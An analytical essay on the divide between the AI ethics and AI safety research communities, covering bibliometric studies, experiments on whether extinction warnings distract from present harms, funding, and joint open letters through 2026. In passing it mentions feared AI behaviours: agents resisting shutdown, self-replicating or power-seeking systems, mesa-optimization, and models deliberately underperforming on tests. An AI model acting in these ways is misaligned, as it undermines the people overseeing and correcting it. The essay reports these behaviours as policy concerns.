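A language model read each paper and scored it from 1 to 4 on engagement and integration. Engagement measured how directly the paper addressed the other field's positions or the tension between the fields. Integration measured how far it brought both fields' concerns into one framework. Scores of 1 and 2 counted as low and scores of 3 and 4 as high, which gives four combinations. The results cover 3,536 papers and exclude 19 whose full text was unavailable.

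| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers | Number of papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 1.36% | 2.71% | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 1.19% | 2.14% | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 1.48% | 0.34% | 32 |

A compartmentalized coexistence paper presents both sets of concerns but ignores the arguments between the fields. A critical bridging paper addresses those arguments and attempts to build something that serves both sides. A radical confrontation paper discusses the other field mainly to reject how it frames the problem.

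Disengagement accounts for 95.4% of the papers, but the bar for engagement was high. An ethics paper about training models on human feedback, a technique that safety researchers helped to develop, gets the lowest engagement score unless it also discusses safety research as a field. Most scientific papers answer a narrow question without discussing how their discipline relates to its neighbours. Judging whether 95.4% is unusual would require the same scores for another pair of neighbouring fields.

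Simple references to the other field are more common. About 40% of safety papers and 25% of ethics papers make at least one, usually in passing.

The clearest difference is that ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's framing (1.48% against 0.34%). Some argued, as Raji and colleagues did, that fears of losing control of AI assume systems that work better than real ones do. Others argued that attention to future catastrophe distracts from present harm. Safety papers were about twice as likely as ethics papers to place the other field's concerns alongside their own without discussing the disagreement.

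The difference is statistically significant, but it amounts to 26 ethics papers compared with 6 safety papers. A typical ethics researcher doesn't write polemics against safety research. The sample may also exaggerate the difference, because ethics conferences accept critical essays as research, while safety researchers do much of their arguing on web forums, which the sample leaves out.

### How reliable were the scores?

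Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the language model by scoring 272 papers themselves, including all 172 that the model had first placed in one of the three rare modes and a random 100 that it had classified as disengaged. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two judges agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. Agreement was modest, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration.

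They then read the model's reasons wherever its scores differed from theirs, and changed their own scores if they found the reasons convincing. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62. The changes probably corrected some human mistakes, but the new figures are not an independent check, because the human scorers had seen the model's answers and reasoning.

The sample of 100 may also have failed to catch misclassified papers. If the model had wrongly labelled 2% of the disengaged papers, correcting the error would move about 67 papers into the three rare modes and enlarge them by 40%. A random sample of 100 would have a 13% chance of containing none of those papers. Nearly all papers would still be disengaged after that correction, but the exact split between confrontation and bridging is less certain.

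### What each field studies

Each field also works on subjects that the other does not. Ethics researchers study the difference between how fair a system is and how fair people think it is, and they design systems together with the people who will be affected. Safety researchers try to imagine the world after artificial general intelligence, and they worry about "mesa-optimization", in which training produces a model that pursues a goal of its own.

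On many subjects, though, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found both fields at work with different questions.

| Shared subject | What ethics researchers mostly ask | What safety researchers mostly ask |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and benchmarks | Do they reveal unfair outcomes? | Do they reveal weak performance, misuse or uncontrollable abilities? |
| Training data | Where did it come from, and is any of it stolen or abusive? | What does the model memorise, and how well does it handle new cases? |
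| Conditions that change after training | Does a fair system stay fair? | Does a reliable system stay reliable? |
| Human values | Whose values should the system follow? | How can a system learn values from examples and feedback? |
| People working with AI agents | How might the agent harm the person using it? | What might the agent do on its own or with other agents? |

The fields overlap most directly on human values. About 31% of the bridging papers dealt with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of the disengaged ones. A typical bridging paper discussed who should choose the principles in a safety technique such as training a model to follow written principles. Confronting papers criticized the same idea, for example by questioning whether anyone can combine conflicting values into a single target.

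The two communities hardly overlap in engineering. None of the 59 bridging papers covered making models robust against deliberate attacks, while a fifth of the disengaged papers did. This seems a missed opportunity, since safeguards can interfere with each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite earlier research in which methods that reduced toxic language made models more biased against marginalised groups, a side effect that a safety team measuring only toxicity would have missed.

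They also found that the language of the two fields had grown more alike over the years, mainly because safety papers moved closer to ethics papers. They are cautious about this finding because researchers in both fields now use the same AI writing tools, which may make everyone's prose more similar.

### Which research did the counts leave out?

Both studies depend on which papers they collected, and the two communities publish in different places. Two of the twelve conferences in Roytburg and Miller's study, FAccT and AIES, focus on AI's fairness and social effects. They supplied 1,349 of the 6,442 papers. The nearest equivalent for safety, SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, supplied 112. The main machine learning conferences supplied many more safety papers, but those had to satisfy reviewers from outside the safety community.

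Much safety work is never presented at a conference. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia. They publish on the forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, in company reports and in preprints. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints, partly because they aren't peer-reviewed and partly because the same work might appear twice.

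This omission could make the gap look too small. Safety researchers who publish at conferences probably have the closest ties to universities, where they are also most likely to meet ethics researchers. Some ethics work is missing too, since lawyers, historians and sociologists often write books and journal articles. These authors may be even further from safety research than the computer scientists at FAccT.

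Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh tried to cover more of the safety side by adding papers from individual researchers and a list of 35 laboratories. The list included Anthropic, OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as well as Google Research and Meta, where many people study reliability without being part of any safety movement. The choice of papers affects the result. *What holds AI safety together?*, a study by students, covered 200 papers. One reader who responded to a request for comments said that adding the output of a few fellowship programmes would at least double that number. The reader also thought that universities might look central partly because those programmes recruit mentors from other institutions.

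### Papers are a poor guide to campaigns

Neither study measured advocacy. Amnesty International and PauseAI don't present papers at machine learning conferences, and a co-authorship network leaves out lobbyists, union organisers and state senators. People can also sign the same open letter without ever having written together, or testify on opposite sides of a bill despite being co-authors.

Research topics don't match the campaigns very closely either. In Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's count of risks, the most common on the safety side was poor model design choices, which came up 282 times. AI systems that improve themselves came up 37 times and agents that resist being shut down 34 times, though these fears are central to the case for a pause. On the ethics side, bias in automated decisions came up 843 times, software that monitors and manages workers 22 times, and unsustainable data centres,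 which some campaigners oppose, only 7 times.

The counts cover researchers, so they are weak evidence about whether campaigners could agree on a demand. They also can't show why the researchers work apart. The more likely explanations are social, such as what people studied, who pays them and where they meet.

### Disciplines, money and meeting places

Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, shaped much of the safety community. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) describes how its ideas combined with the study of existential risk to form a new research field. The community grew through career advice, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. A mathematics student could read a forum post about extinction, get advice on changing careers and join a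 safety laboratory without taking a course on discrimination law.

Ethics researchers are more likely than safety researchers to come from critical social science, law, philosophy or the parts of computer science that study fairness. Two particularly strong influences are science and technology studies, which examines how societies shape the tools they use, and the civil rights work of groups like the American Civil Liberties Union.

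The two communities also have different funders, although the available figures are rough. bradleclerc estimates that safety research received $110 million to $130 million in outside funding in 2024, about 60% of it from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the foundation of the technology billionaire Dustin Moskovitz. The next largest source was Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund. These figures exclude AI companies' spending on their own safety teams.

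Ethics research has relied on universities, government agencies and many smaller grants from progressive foundations. In October 2025, ten foundations, including MacArthur, Ford and the Omidyar Network, announced Humanity AI, a joint programme worth $500 million over five years. That averages $100 million a year, well below the $130 million or more that bradleclerc expected Open Philanthropy to grant in 2025, and it also has to pay for work on education, culture and the economy. bradleclerc describes the programme as about four times what Open Philanthropy spends on AI safety in a year, but this compares a five-year total with one year's spending.

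bradleclerc argues that this division discourages joint work. Someone who wants to examine a model's internal workings for racial bias may seem too political to one set of funders and too technical to the other. That is plausible, but the further claim that a researcher who does both "basically doesn't exist" goes too far. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite ethics papers that use interpretability methods to look for bias, and more than half of Roytburg and Miller's regular authors had used the vocabulary of both fields.

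The two communities share some venues. *Mind the Gap!* appeared in the proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose conference is meant to bring them together. But Roytburg and Miller point out that even its call for papers tended to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. They would like joint tracks that require technical and social scientists to write papers together and have reviewers from both sides judge them.

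## Does attention to one agenda take it from the other?

The two communities mostly have separate funders and meeting places, but many ethics researchers believe that safety campaigns still hurt their cause. According to their distraction argument, people have limited attention and money to spend on the problems of AI, and warnings of catastrophe compete for both with complaints about biased or abusive systems. They conclude that as the warnings get louder, the people whom AI already harms get less help.

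Attention and money are limited, but the two causes may not draw on the same supply, because new interest in AI risk could come at the expense of subjects unrelated to AI. Häggström contrasts a fixed pool, in which one field's gain is the other's loss, with a pool that grows when either field attracts interest. Suppose newspapers publish 100 articles a month about the dangers of AI, 60 of them about present harms. After a famous open letter on extinction, the total doubles to 200, with 80 about present harms, so their share falls from 60% to 40% even though they get 20 more articles. Ethics researchers could then complain of being crowded out, their critics could reply that they get more coverage than before, and both would be correct.

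### Who makes the argument

The argument became common in mid-2023, after the pause letter and the one-sentence statement on extinction. That June, *Nature*'s editors told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*). Meredith Whittaker, Deborah Raji, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru made similar complaints that year. So did people with a commercial interest in light rules for frontier models, including Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, and Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere.

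Gebru and some others suspect that companies talk about extinction to divert attention. Even if they are right about the companies' motives, the talk may not have that effect.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues examined the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. They divided it into four supposed effects of such talk: more hype and investment, more influence for technology executives, companies steering debate towards the future, and politicians legislating for the future. They asked whether each effect existed, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it hurt work on present harms. They found the argument largely unsupported. For example, investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT more simply explains both the investment and the fear.

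Although Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, the paper concedes that there are some trade-offs. For example, removing bias and abuse from training data helps with present harms but might do nothing to prevent loss of control.

The argument could be about public concern, research funding or lawmakers' time. Most of the good evidence is about public concern.

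### Do extinction warnings reduce concern about present harms?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments from 2024, which recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

One group of participants read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, that presented AI as a catastrophic threat. A second group read five about its immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how significant they would be if they happened.

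The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 and 0.25 points on a five-point scale in the two experiments that measured this. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses.

| Rating of immediate harms | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
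| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the February rise was statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for multiple comparisons. The fall of 0.42 in May narrowly missed the usual cut-off of 0.05, with a corrected P value (the probability of so large a difference arising by chance if the headlines had no effect) of 0.051. This fall is the best evidence for the distraction argument in the three experiments, but the paper's confident title does not reflect it.

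The larger June experiment found a slight rise instead. A simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.16 points on a ten-point scale, which would hardly matter to a campaigner. But the June participants were all American, so that experiment can't rule out a larger effect on British readers.

The study's design also let participants give both kinds of harm a high rating, whereas a foundation with money for one more grant has to choose. And reading five headlines once is very different from reading months of news coverage. Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems, in the University of Zurich's press release about the study, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, similarly concludes that the result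 is evidence against distraction in individuals but does not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

In response to the paper, Arvind Narayanan said publicly that he had been wrong about the distraction argument, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He also did not think the fear about policy had come true.

### Two smaller studies from 2023

Both Häggström and Swoboda et al. rely on figures that Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance, gathered in late 2023. After coverage of AI extinction risk surged that spring, Google searches for prominent ethics researchers and organisations mostly held steady or rose, and the researchers gained Twitter followers faster than before.

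ChatGPT is the obvious confounder because it had made people curious about almost everything to do with AI, so interest in ethics might have grown even faster if nobody had mentioned extinction. Grunewald tried to adjust for general interest in AI with a statistical model of searches since January 2022. In that model, interest in extinction slightly reduced searches about copyright and slightly increased searches for Buolamwini's organisation, the Algorithmic Justice League. Most other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The model assumes that nothing else affected both kinds of search, which Grunewald admitted was unrealistic.

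*More evidence x risk amplifies action against current AI* reports a small experiment that Friedrich ran with 82 students for a course on AI safety. Some answered questions about AI safety first, and others answered questions about AI bias first. Thinking about safety first did not reduce concern about bias on any measure, and it increased support for policies against bias. Students who worried more about one problem tended to worry more about the other, but the correlation was weak (0.28).

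Friedrich made six comparisons, three attitudes in each direction, and found one significant effect. Six independent tests would have about a 26% chance of producing at least one significant result even if the order of the questions made no difference. The experiment also found no sign of distraction, but it is too small to add much to the Zurich result.

### Which warnings move people to act?

Campaigners need people who will sign, vote or turn up, and concern alone may not produce them. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Unlike the Zurich ratings, this method forces people to choose between messages.

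Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall, and came last or second to last in most groups. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage more easily with problems that resemble something in their own lives.

Inequality, one of the ethics community's central concerns, also did badly, so that community has little reason to be pleased with this result. The method ranks messages against one another but doesn't measure how many people each would move to act. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw them as a reason for political action, because they thought retraining was their own responsibility.

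A British trial in March 2026 came closer to measuring action. Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, had 3,467 adults read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder, reports that environmental harms scored 100 on the trial's index, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Social Change Lab wants campaigners to use such findings, and its funding request, *How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing*, budgets for a workshop for practitioners.

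Extinction came last in both tests. Jobs came first in the American test but well behind the environment in the British one, so the best message probably depends on the country and on how researchers ask.

The essay also compares PauseAI's largest protest, which drew about 300 people in London in February 2026, with a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, which collected more than 1,800 signatures. Signing a petition takes much less time than marching, so the numbers exaggerate the difference in support, but the petition did stop the project.

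Some people may still be persuaded about extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people who attended a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%. Among newcomers to the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them, while no self-described expert raised theirs and 20% lowered them. But the respondents had chosen to attend, and they reported only their beliefs, not what they would do about the risk.

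A message that moves so few people to act is unlikely to crowd out the others. Perhaps more importantly, these results give safety campaigners a reason to talk about the ethics community's subjects. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that concern about everyday harms will create "policy demand" for rules that also reduce catastrophic risk. Ethics campaigners might welcome the help, but they would have good reason to object if people signed because of their electricity bills and the resulting law regulated only training runs.

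### Did safety take research money from ethics?

Safety research has taken money from ethics research only if some funder would otherwise have spent that money on it. The largest outside funders of safety research, Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn's fund, supported it because they feared catastrophe, and there is little reason to think they would otherwise have paid for ethics research such as audits of welfare software.

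Grunewald's grant figures also give no sign that ethics organisations were losing their own funders. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021 and a three-year grant of $1.33 million in August 2023, which raised Ford's annual support from about $114,000 to about $443,000. Ford gave Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute a three-year grant of $1 million in 2021 and a two-year grant of $1.1 million in August 2023. In November 2023, ten foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, and the $500 million Humanity AI programme followed two years later.

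Foundations take months to approve a grant, so some of the 2023 funding may reflect decisions made before the extinction warnings. The totals also can't show how much ethics research would have received if AI safety had remained little known. Still, they are more consistent with overall funding growing than with the two fields competing for a fixed amount.

Direct competition is more plausible inside AI companies, where one executive may control the budget for both kinds of work. Ethics researchers have a grievance here, because some companies that dismissed internal critics of algorithmic harm later invested heavily in alignment. But companies have cut both kinds of work. Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in March 2023, and OpenAI broke up its team on long-term alignment in May 2024. There is no sign that the money from either cut went to the other community, and pressure to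 release products is a likelier cause of both.

### Did safety take lawmakers' time?

A committee of Britain's House of Lords concluded that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. These included cyberattacks, terrorist content and disinformation, so the committee was not simply siding with the ethics community.

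The strongest example is the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe, and one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally concentrate on global dangers, much as climate summits discuss warming and leave local air pollution to national governments. That is partly reasonable, but companies also sell face recognition and fraud scores across borders.

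US politics offers less support for the argument. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. In the months after the extinction warnings, members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and transparency. In 2024 California's Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, which addressed catastrophic risk.

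Swoboda and colleagues treat that veto as evidence against the distraction argument, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because legislators had already spent months on SB 1047 before the veto. Introducing a bill in Congress, by contrast, takes little time. A better test is which laws take effect, and Europe's recent record on that looks worse for the ethics community. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act postponed the rules on high-risk uses, while the duties on general-purpose models had already begun. That pattern fits the distraction argument, but business lobbying and delays to the technical standards that the high-risk rules depend on could also explain it.

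Both communities probably lose more of lawmakers' time to the industry than to each other. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that AI companies and their allies have held over 530 ministerial-level meetings in Britain, 8.7 times as many as other groups. If that ratio covers all other groups combined, the country's campaigners, academics and unions had about 60 meetings between them.

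### Which community lost when Britain renamed its institute?

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models. Its original remit included the effects of AI on society as well as loss of control and dangerous capabilities. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

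The ethics community lost more, because the government had explicitly removed one of that community's main concerns from the work of its AI institute. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research organisation that studies the social effects of AI, objected. The loss was more symbolic than practical, because the government's institute had always worked mostly on frontier models and had never regulated welfare software or police cameras.

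The UK's AI Security Institute dropped "safety" from its name but kept most of its safety work. It still tests frontier models, and in July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research.

This case supports the distraction argument in one respect, because ministers cut the ethics part when they narrowed the remit of a body that served both agendas. But the new priorities were crime and national security, not extinction risk, and the government was presenting AI mainly as a source of economic growth. Days earlier, Britain and the United States had refused to sign a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI at a summit in Paris.

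The American government went further that summer. It dropped "safety" from the name of its own institute and, in its AI plan, called for removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from official guidance on AI risk. A government that wants faster AI development can take attention from both the ethics and safety communities.

### Who asks the other side to be quiet?

Häggström found that calls for the other side to step back came overwhelmingly from ethicists, though he had expected each side to accuse the other of stealing attention. His finding fits the pattern in published papers, where ethics researchers reject the other field's framing more often than safety researchers do. The safety researchers he spoke to almost never objected to ethicists' work, only to being told to stop talking about extinction. He found little of this kind from the safety side beyond an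 occasional snide remark from Eliezer Yudkowsky and comparisons such as Geoffrey Hinton's statement that bias needed urgent attention but machines smarter than people were a more serious threat.

Häggström says he mostly sympathizes with the safety side, and what safety researchers tell a sympathetic colleague may be incomplete. An ethicist can also reply that the side with less money and influence has more reason to complain. The rough figures for outside funding don't show a large gap in recent years, but they leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. Safety researchers also have better access to the companies' most capable models and to the executives who make decisions about those models.

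Disagreement about whether the danger exists may explain the asymmetry better than money does. Many ethicists think extinction from AI is a fantasy, which gives them a reason to want it off the agenda. Most safety researchers accept that discrimination is real but rank it lower, so they have no need to ask anyone to stop discussing it. Ranking it lower can still do harm if a minister concludes that fixing biased welfare software can wait.

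## When have the two communities campaigned together?

The two communities had a good chance to campaign together over the pause letter of March 2023, but they quarrelled in public. By September 2026, human rights groups were themselves demanding a halt to frontier AI development.

### The reply to the pause letter

The pause letter cited *Stochastic Parrots*, which had urged researchers to back off from ever larger language models. But the paper's four listed authors published a mostly hostile reply to the letter on 31 March 2023.

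Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, rejected the letter's account of the danger. They considered "powerful digital minds" imaginary and blamed the fear of them on longtermism, a philosophy that gives great weight to the far future. They argued that such language makes software sound conscious, so people trust its output too readily and forget that its builders are responsible for it. They also denied that society must "adapt" to whatever a few companies decided to build.

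Their main complaint was that the letter did not address how AI companies were exploiting workers and taking data on a massive scale, how synthetic media was spreading prejudice and polluting public information, or how power was becoming concentrated in a few hands. One of the four, Margaret Mitchell, also objected that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

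They wanted laws requiring developers to disclose their training data and model designs, tell people when they are looking at synthetic media, and take responsibility for what their products generate. They also wanted the people most affected to have a say, including migrants who face automated border controls and workers who develop post-traumatic stress from filtering a model's output.

The two sides shared some demands, including watermarks and other systems for telling synthetic media from real media. Both also thought that decisions about powerful AI "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", in the letter's words. Gebru and colleagues added that academics should not make those decisions either, because many academics depend on Silicon Valley for money.

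The reply did not argue that a pause would do harm. It also objected to the assumption that the race to build larger systems was inevitable, a point that supporters of a pause could use. But the critics had good reasons not to sign the letter. Every harm they listed would have continued during a six-month pause. Signing would also have meant endorsing the letter's reasons, which took up much of the text. The copy in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) asks whether we should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Anyone who thought such minds were a fantasy would have been uncomfortable signing.

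The dispute continued at the Bletchley summit that November. In a statement published by the AI Now Institute, civil society groups there asked governments to prioritize well-established harms, such as those from software that sets workers' pay or decides who gets social benefits.

### Agreeing on a policy without agreeing on the reasons

Two years before the pause letter, Stix and Maas (2021) proposed a way to avoid this kind of failure in *Bridging the Gap*. They borrowed the "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law, in which people adopt a rule together and set aside their disagreement about why it is right. In a famous example, governments with very different religions and ideologies accepted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights without agreeing on where rights come from.

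Stix and Maas noted that activists and lawyers from both communities had already worked together for years on military AI. They suggested that the two communities could also agree on policies about AI disinformation and secretive systems that shape people's behaviour, each for its own reasons and without having to persuade the other. Both might similarly support a proposal from researchers that laboratories consider possible misuse before they publish a new model. One supporter may worry about criminals using the model against vulnerable people, while another may think that careless publication habits will become disastrous once AI is far more advanced.

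They recommended this kind of agreement where people are unlikely to settle the underlying dispute soon but must act before then. On practical grounds, they argued that politicians who see researchers quarrelling may start to treat them as rival interest groups rather than as experts.

They cited two historical cases in support. In 2003, a bitter public debate between two leading figures in nanotechnology reduced the field to a caricature, and researchers missed a chance to interest politicians in developing the technology responsibly. By contrast, the scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s agreed closely on concrete policies and built links with officials and with Soviet scientists. Their work helped produce the 1972 arms control treaty. Two chosen cases can't show that unity usually works, and the Cold War gave both governments their own reasons to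 sign. But the missile campaigners all wanted to stop a particular system, and many AI coalitions lack such a shared target.

Stix and Maas also described how these agreements can go wrong. An alliance may break down without warning when circumstances change, because its members never worked out how far they agreed. A quick deal can also cut short a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy. The worst result, in their view, is an agreement on vague principles such as "responsible AI", which hides the disagreement and gives a government nothing definite to do.

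### What three joint statements demanded

The joint statements of 2025 and 2026 differ greatly in how much they ask for and how precisely they ask for it.

| Statement | Limits on development | Limits on deployment and use | Other demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | None specified | None specified | An international agreement on red lines, with enforcement, by the end of 2026 |
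| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | No superintelligence without scientific consensus and public support; no systems that replicate or improve themselves autonomously or resist shutdown; review before anyone develops highly autonomous systems | No exploitation of children's emotional attachment; no exploitation of data on users' mental or emotional states; tests of chatbots before deployment; labels on realistic AI content | Liability for developers and deployers; criminal penalties for some executives |
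| Moratorium call, September 2026 | An immediate halt to the development and financing of frontier AI; a ban on capabilities that nobody can reliably control | An immediate halt to the deployment and sale of frontier AI; strict controls in critical sectors such as health and finance | Disclosure of safety spending, incidents and failed tests; civil and criminal liability |

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* comes closest to the failure that Stix and Maas feared. Its signatories warned of engineered pandemics and loss of human control, as well as mass unemployment and "systematic human rights violations". They wanted governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines", but did not propose any. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* notes that many of the same people had signed a more specific statement a year earlier, which called for bans on AI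 that copies itself, seeks power, carries out cyberattacks by itself or deliberately underperforms on tests. All four are typical safety concerns. The 2025 call added the ethics community's concerns to its list of dangers, but it did not propose a red line against uses such as face recognition in the street.

The organisers did at least set a deadline, so people can check whether governments have met it.

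*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is much more detailed, with 33 principles that came out of a three-day meeting in New Orleans that January. Only a handful restrict what companies may build, and most concern how AI treats people or the responsibilities of the companies that sell it. Under one, for example, AI that does the work of a doctor, lawyer or therapist would have to meet the professional duties of humans in those jobs.

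The declaration's ban on superintelligence closely follows the October 2025 statement, with one small change. The earlier statement required scientific consensus that development "will be done safely and controllably", according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The declaration requires consensus only that it "can be done safely and controllably". The newer condition is easier to meet, because scientists might agree that a safe method exists without expecting companies to use it.

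The declaration leaves out the ethics community's oldest complaint, racial and sexual discrimination. It has principles on privacy, liberty and manipulation, but none on police or welfare software or the environmental effects of AI. An agency could follow most of the 33 principles and still use a fraud score that wrongly flags more claimants from one ethnic group than another. The organisers may have left out discrimination to keep conservatives in the coalition, or they may have been more interested in children and chatbots.

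The moratorium call is the strictest of the three. Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026) reproduces the text, which civil society groups issued on 29 September. The groups want governments to stop frontier development immediately and negotiate a binding treaty, and they ask investors to stop financing frontier development. The halt would last until governments and companies had met five conditions, including independent certification of each model against international standards for both safety and human rights.

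These demands go beyond the 2023 pause letter in two ways. This moratorium would stop the deployment and sale of existing frontier models, whereas the letter would have left GPT-4 on sale. It would also deny certification to a model that violated human rights, even if its developer could reliably control it. Frontier development could therefore resume only after progress on both communities' concerns.

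The text is less clear about which models it covers. The signatories define frontier AI as advanced or autonomous models with "the potential to cause severe or widespread harm to humans". A regulator would need a test or threshold to apply that definition, and supporters of the moratorium could disagree sharply about where to set it. The definition would probably exclude the older systems that first alarmed the ethics community, such as COMPAS and simple fraud scores. The condition on critical sectors might cover some of them, but it is only one of the requirements for ending the moratorium.

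### Who signed and who stayed out

More than 200 people signed the Red Lines call, including ten Nobel laureates, the economist Joseph Stiglitz, and former presidents of Ireland and Colombia. Transformer reported that senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it but the heads of all three companies did not. The bigger absence was the US government, which complained in its AI plan that too many international efforts promoted "burdensome regulations" and foreign values.

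The Pro-Human Declaration attracted a politically broader group. Its 908 individual signatories include Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, Yoshua Bengio, and the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman. The declaration also has the signatures of 313 organisations.

Signing the declaration commits people to less than its long list of principles suggests. In the version published as the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), the signatories "agree with the spirit" of the principles, and the institute alone takes responsibility for the preamble. This helps people with different views sign together, as Stix and Maas recommended, but it also lets a signatory disown any particular clause later.

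The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, supported the spirit of the declaration but attached its own statement. In it, the institute called for stronger collective bargaining, a voice for workers in AI research and protection of workers' civil rights. It also warned against conceding that AI adoption is inevitable. A safety campaigner might be satisfied with an AI that does most jobs but stays under human control, while a union would not.

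The organisers of the moratorium call came from the AI ethics side. Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian press freedom group, was among the signatories of the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. The organisers describe their fields as digital and labour rights, corporate accountability, gender and racial justice, education, environmental justice and civil liberties. They do not list AI safety, so they took up the safety community's best-known demand without presenting themselves as part of that community.

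Their language had also changed since 2023. The signatories mention experts' warnings of an existential threat, then turn immediately to fraud, surveillance, weapons and lost jobs. They also want governments to ban self-improving AI that could advance beyond people's ability to contain it. The day after the call, the same rights organisation published an opinion piece titled *A global moratorium is the only path to avoid AI apocalypse*, a headline many ethics campaigners would have mocked three years earlier.

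The Elders, a group of retired world leaders, have also combined the two agendas. They issued a declaration that treats mass surveillance, discrimination and the military's premature use of commercial AI as urgent, alongside potentially catastrophic biological, chemical and nuclear risks.

### Many letters, few shared signatures

This convergence has not produced a single campaign. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compares four other open letters from the second half of 2026. Pielemeier directs the Global Network Initiative, a coalition that works on human rights in the technology industry.

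| Letter | Signatories | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Pacing the Frontier, July | 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies | Building the means to slow development |
| Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators, September | More than 200 academics, campaigners and professional evaluators | What outside testers need for their work to be credible |
| Trust Needs Evidence, October | 141 academics, civil society leaders, company staff and officials | Principles for independent evaluation |
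| Centering Human Rights in AI Governance, October | 84 academics, campaigners and technical experts, mostly from Africa, Asia, Latin America and other regions outside the rich West | Human rights, inequality and oversight |

All four groups were responding to the speed of AI development and wanted independent oversight. Three also wanted shared standards for judging AI systems. But relatively few people signed more than one letter, and the organisers worked separately at about the same time. Pielemeier calls this a "critical lack of stakeholder coordination".

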